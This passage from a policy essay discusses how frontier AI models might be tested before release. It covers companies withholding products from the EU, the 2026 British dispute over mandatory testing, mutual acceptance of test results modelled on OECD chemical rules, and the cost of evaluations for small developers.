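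A public laboratory could do the difficult work of testing open-weight models. It would need no permission, because the weights are public, and every host and deployer could rely on the same results, much as companies under REACH share studies of the same chemical. Hosts could then refuse to run a model that failed, or run it only with filters, but criminals could still run it on their own computers.

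### Products withheld from strict markets

Developers can also avoid a national rule by staying out of the country. There are several documented cases of companies delaying AI products in the EU:

- Google postponed the launch of its Bard chatbot in June 2023 after Ireland's data protection regulator said it had not received enough information about privacy. The chatbot reached the EU a month later.
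- Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features because of EU competition rules. They arrived on European iPhones about five months after their American launch.
- Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, citing unpredictable regulation. Its licence for Llama 3.2 that September denied rights in those models to people and companies based in the EU.

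The cases show that even a market of about 450 million people may not get every product immediately. They are weaker evidence about safety testing, because the disputes over Bard and Apple Intelligence concerned privacy and competition, and all three cases came before the AI Act's duties on frontier models took effect. Google and Apple also delayed their products rather than abandoning the market. Territorial restrictions do little to limit the spread of open weights. The Llama licence could stop a law-abiding European company from using the model, but it could not stop anyone from copying the files.

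Withholding a model from a country also leaves that country exposed. If a developer kept its best hacking model out of Britain, attackers elsewhere could still use it against British hospitals, but the hospitals' security teams could not use it to find flaws first.

### The British dispute

Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made a similar argument on 6 December 2026 against a legal duty to test frontier models before release. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports his warning that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models under such a law, and his claim that no single country could pass one. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear.

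The day before, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, had asked developers to let independent testers examine their models before release, and warned that "Released models cannot be recalled" (Constantin (2026), in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she compared such testing to safety assessment in aviation and medicine, and wanted it to cover open-weight models. She also contrasted AISI's annual budget of £80 million with more than £2 trillion of global spending on AI.

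AISI has no legal right to test models, so it relies on developers' cooperation. According to a Guardian report that Constantin cites, officials fear that AISI would lose early access to American models under a new regulator. The Commons committee argues instead that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. It says British law lacks, among other things, statutory access to models, a requirement for safety evidence before release, controls on internal use and a power to halt deployment.

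Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about the legal power, so the disagreement is about how companies would respond. Suppose a developer earns 3% of its $30 billion annual revenue in Britain. Leaving would cost it $900 million a year. A 30-day wait would cost at most $75 million, and probably much less, because most customers would keep paying for the previous model. A company that already lets AISI test its models would have little reason to leave if the law made that testing mandatory.

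A power to refuse approval is more threatening. A refusal in London might lead regulators elsewhere to ask questions, so a developer could decide to launch in Britain last. Reynolds's argument is also strong for models that developers do not intend to sell in Britain. AISI may see them today because a company wants its help, and no British sales rule could replace that goodwill. Parliament could reduce the risk by starting with a duty to submit models for testing, with a firm deadline and no veto. This would bind companies that refuse to cooperate and change little for the rest.

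The government has not ruled out legislation. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote to Byrne in September that the full range of interventions remained under consideration. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that independent experts should be able to check whether developers manage risks effectively, possibly from inside the companies. Byrne pressed him on whether the companies would accept this, given how much evidence Anthropic had removed from METR's October report. Burnham replied that his principles came partly from conversations with the companies, some of which had told him that governments needed to intervene (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

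### Accepting each other's tests

Burnham would prefer to act internationally. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants the group to agree on technical standards, transparency and independent verification, while keeping the option of acting earlier at home. A common rule would remove the reason to favour one country over another. The obstacle is the US government. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", hours before Burnham called there for a single set of global standards.

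Countries can cooperate on safety testing without agreeing on what to allow. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted each other's chemical safety data. If a laboratory in one country follows the agreed test methods and quality rules, regulators in the others may not require the company to repeat the study. Each country still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical. The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saved more than €300 million a year.

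A similar agreement for AI would let a developer submit the same evaluation in London, Brussels and Washington, so a small country's rule would add little delay. It would need shared methods and a way to check the testers, and governments have neither yet. In a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology notes that the EU's code, the American state laws and CAISI's work do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. Maheshwari and colleagues have drafted a single report format meant to satisfy the internal-use requirements of SB 53, RAISE and the EU code.

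### Who pays?

Running tests on a computer is cheap for a frontier developer. As calculated earlier, even 299 attempts at each of AISI's 71 shorter hacking tasks would cost about $212,000. Studies with human participants cost more. The novice trial by Hong and colleagues scheduled 153 people for 39 four-hour sessions each, or almost 24,000 hours. At an assumed $25 an hour, the participants' time alone would cost about $600,000, excluding laboratory space, materials and scientists' pay.

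These sums are small next to a frontier developer's budget, but a compute threshold can also apply to much smaller companies. DeepSeek put the cost of its V3 model's final training run in 2024 at about $5.6 million. The run took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so at the same price per operation, reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 would cost about $17 million, and reaching California's 10^26 about $170 million. DeepSeek's figure excludes research, staff and failed experiments, and newer chips have probably lowered the price per operation.

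Suppose a full set of evaluations costs $5 million per model. That would add about 30% to the cost of a $17 million training run, but only 0.5% to that of a $1 billion one. A rule that hardly affects OpenAI could therefore determine whether a start-up can release a model at all. Khan makes this point about OpenAI's blueprint, arguing that although it promises to protect start-ups, its tests and audits would act as a "tollbooth" for companies entering the frontier tier. The blueprint doesn't define the threshold for that tier or specify who would pay, so nobody can yet tell whether it would protect established companies from competition.

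Higher thresholds help small companies, but revenue and training budgets are poor measures of danger. A company with few sales could cheaply fine-tune another developer's open-weight model into an excellent hacking tool. If the law exempts that company, customers and attackers get an untested model.

Paying for the test is a better way to help small developers. The US Food and Drug Administration charges more than $4 million to review a new drug application that includes clinical data, and can waive the fee for a small company's first application. The company still has to run the trials, which account for most of the expense. An AI law could go further and have a public body such as CAISI run the tests, charging large developers the full cost and small ones little or nothing. Khan suggests that with only about five frontier labs, government-run assessment might be faster and more independent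 than a new industry of private assessors. This would require a much larger budget than CAISI has now, but a start-up with one dangerous model would face the same test as a company with $50 billion.
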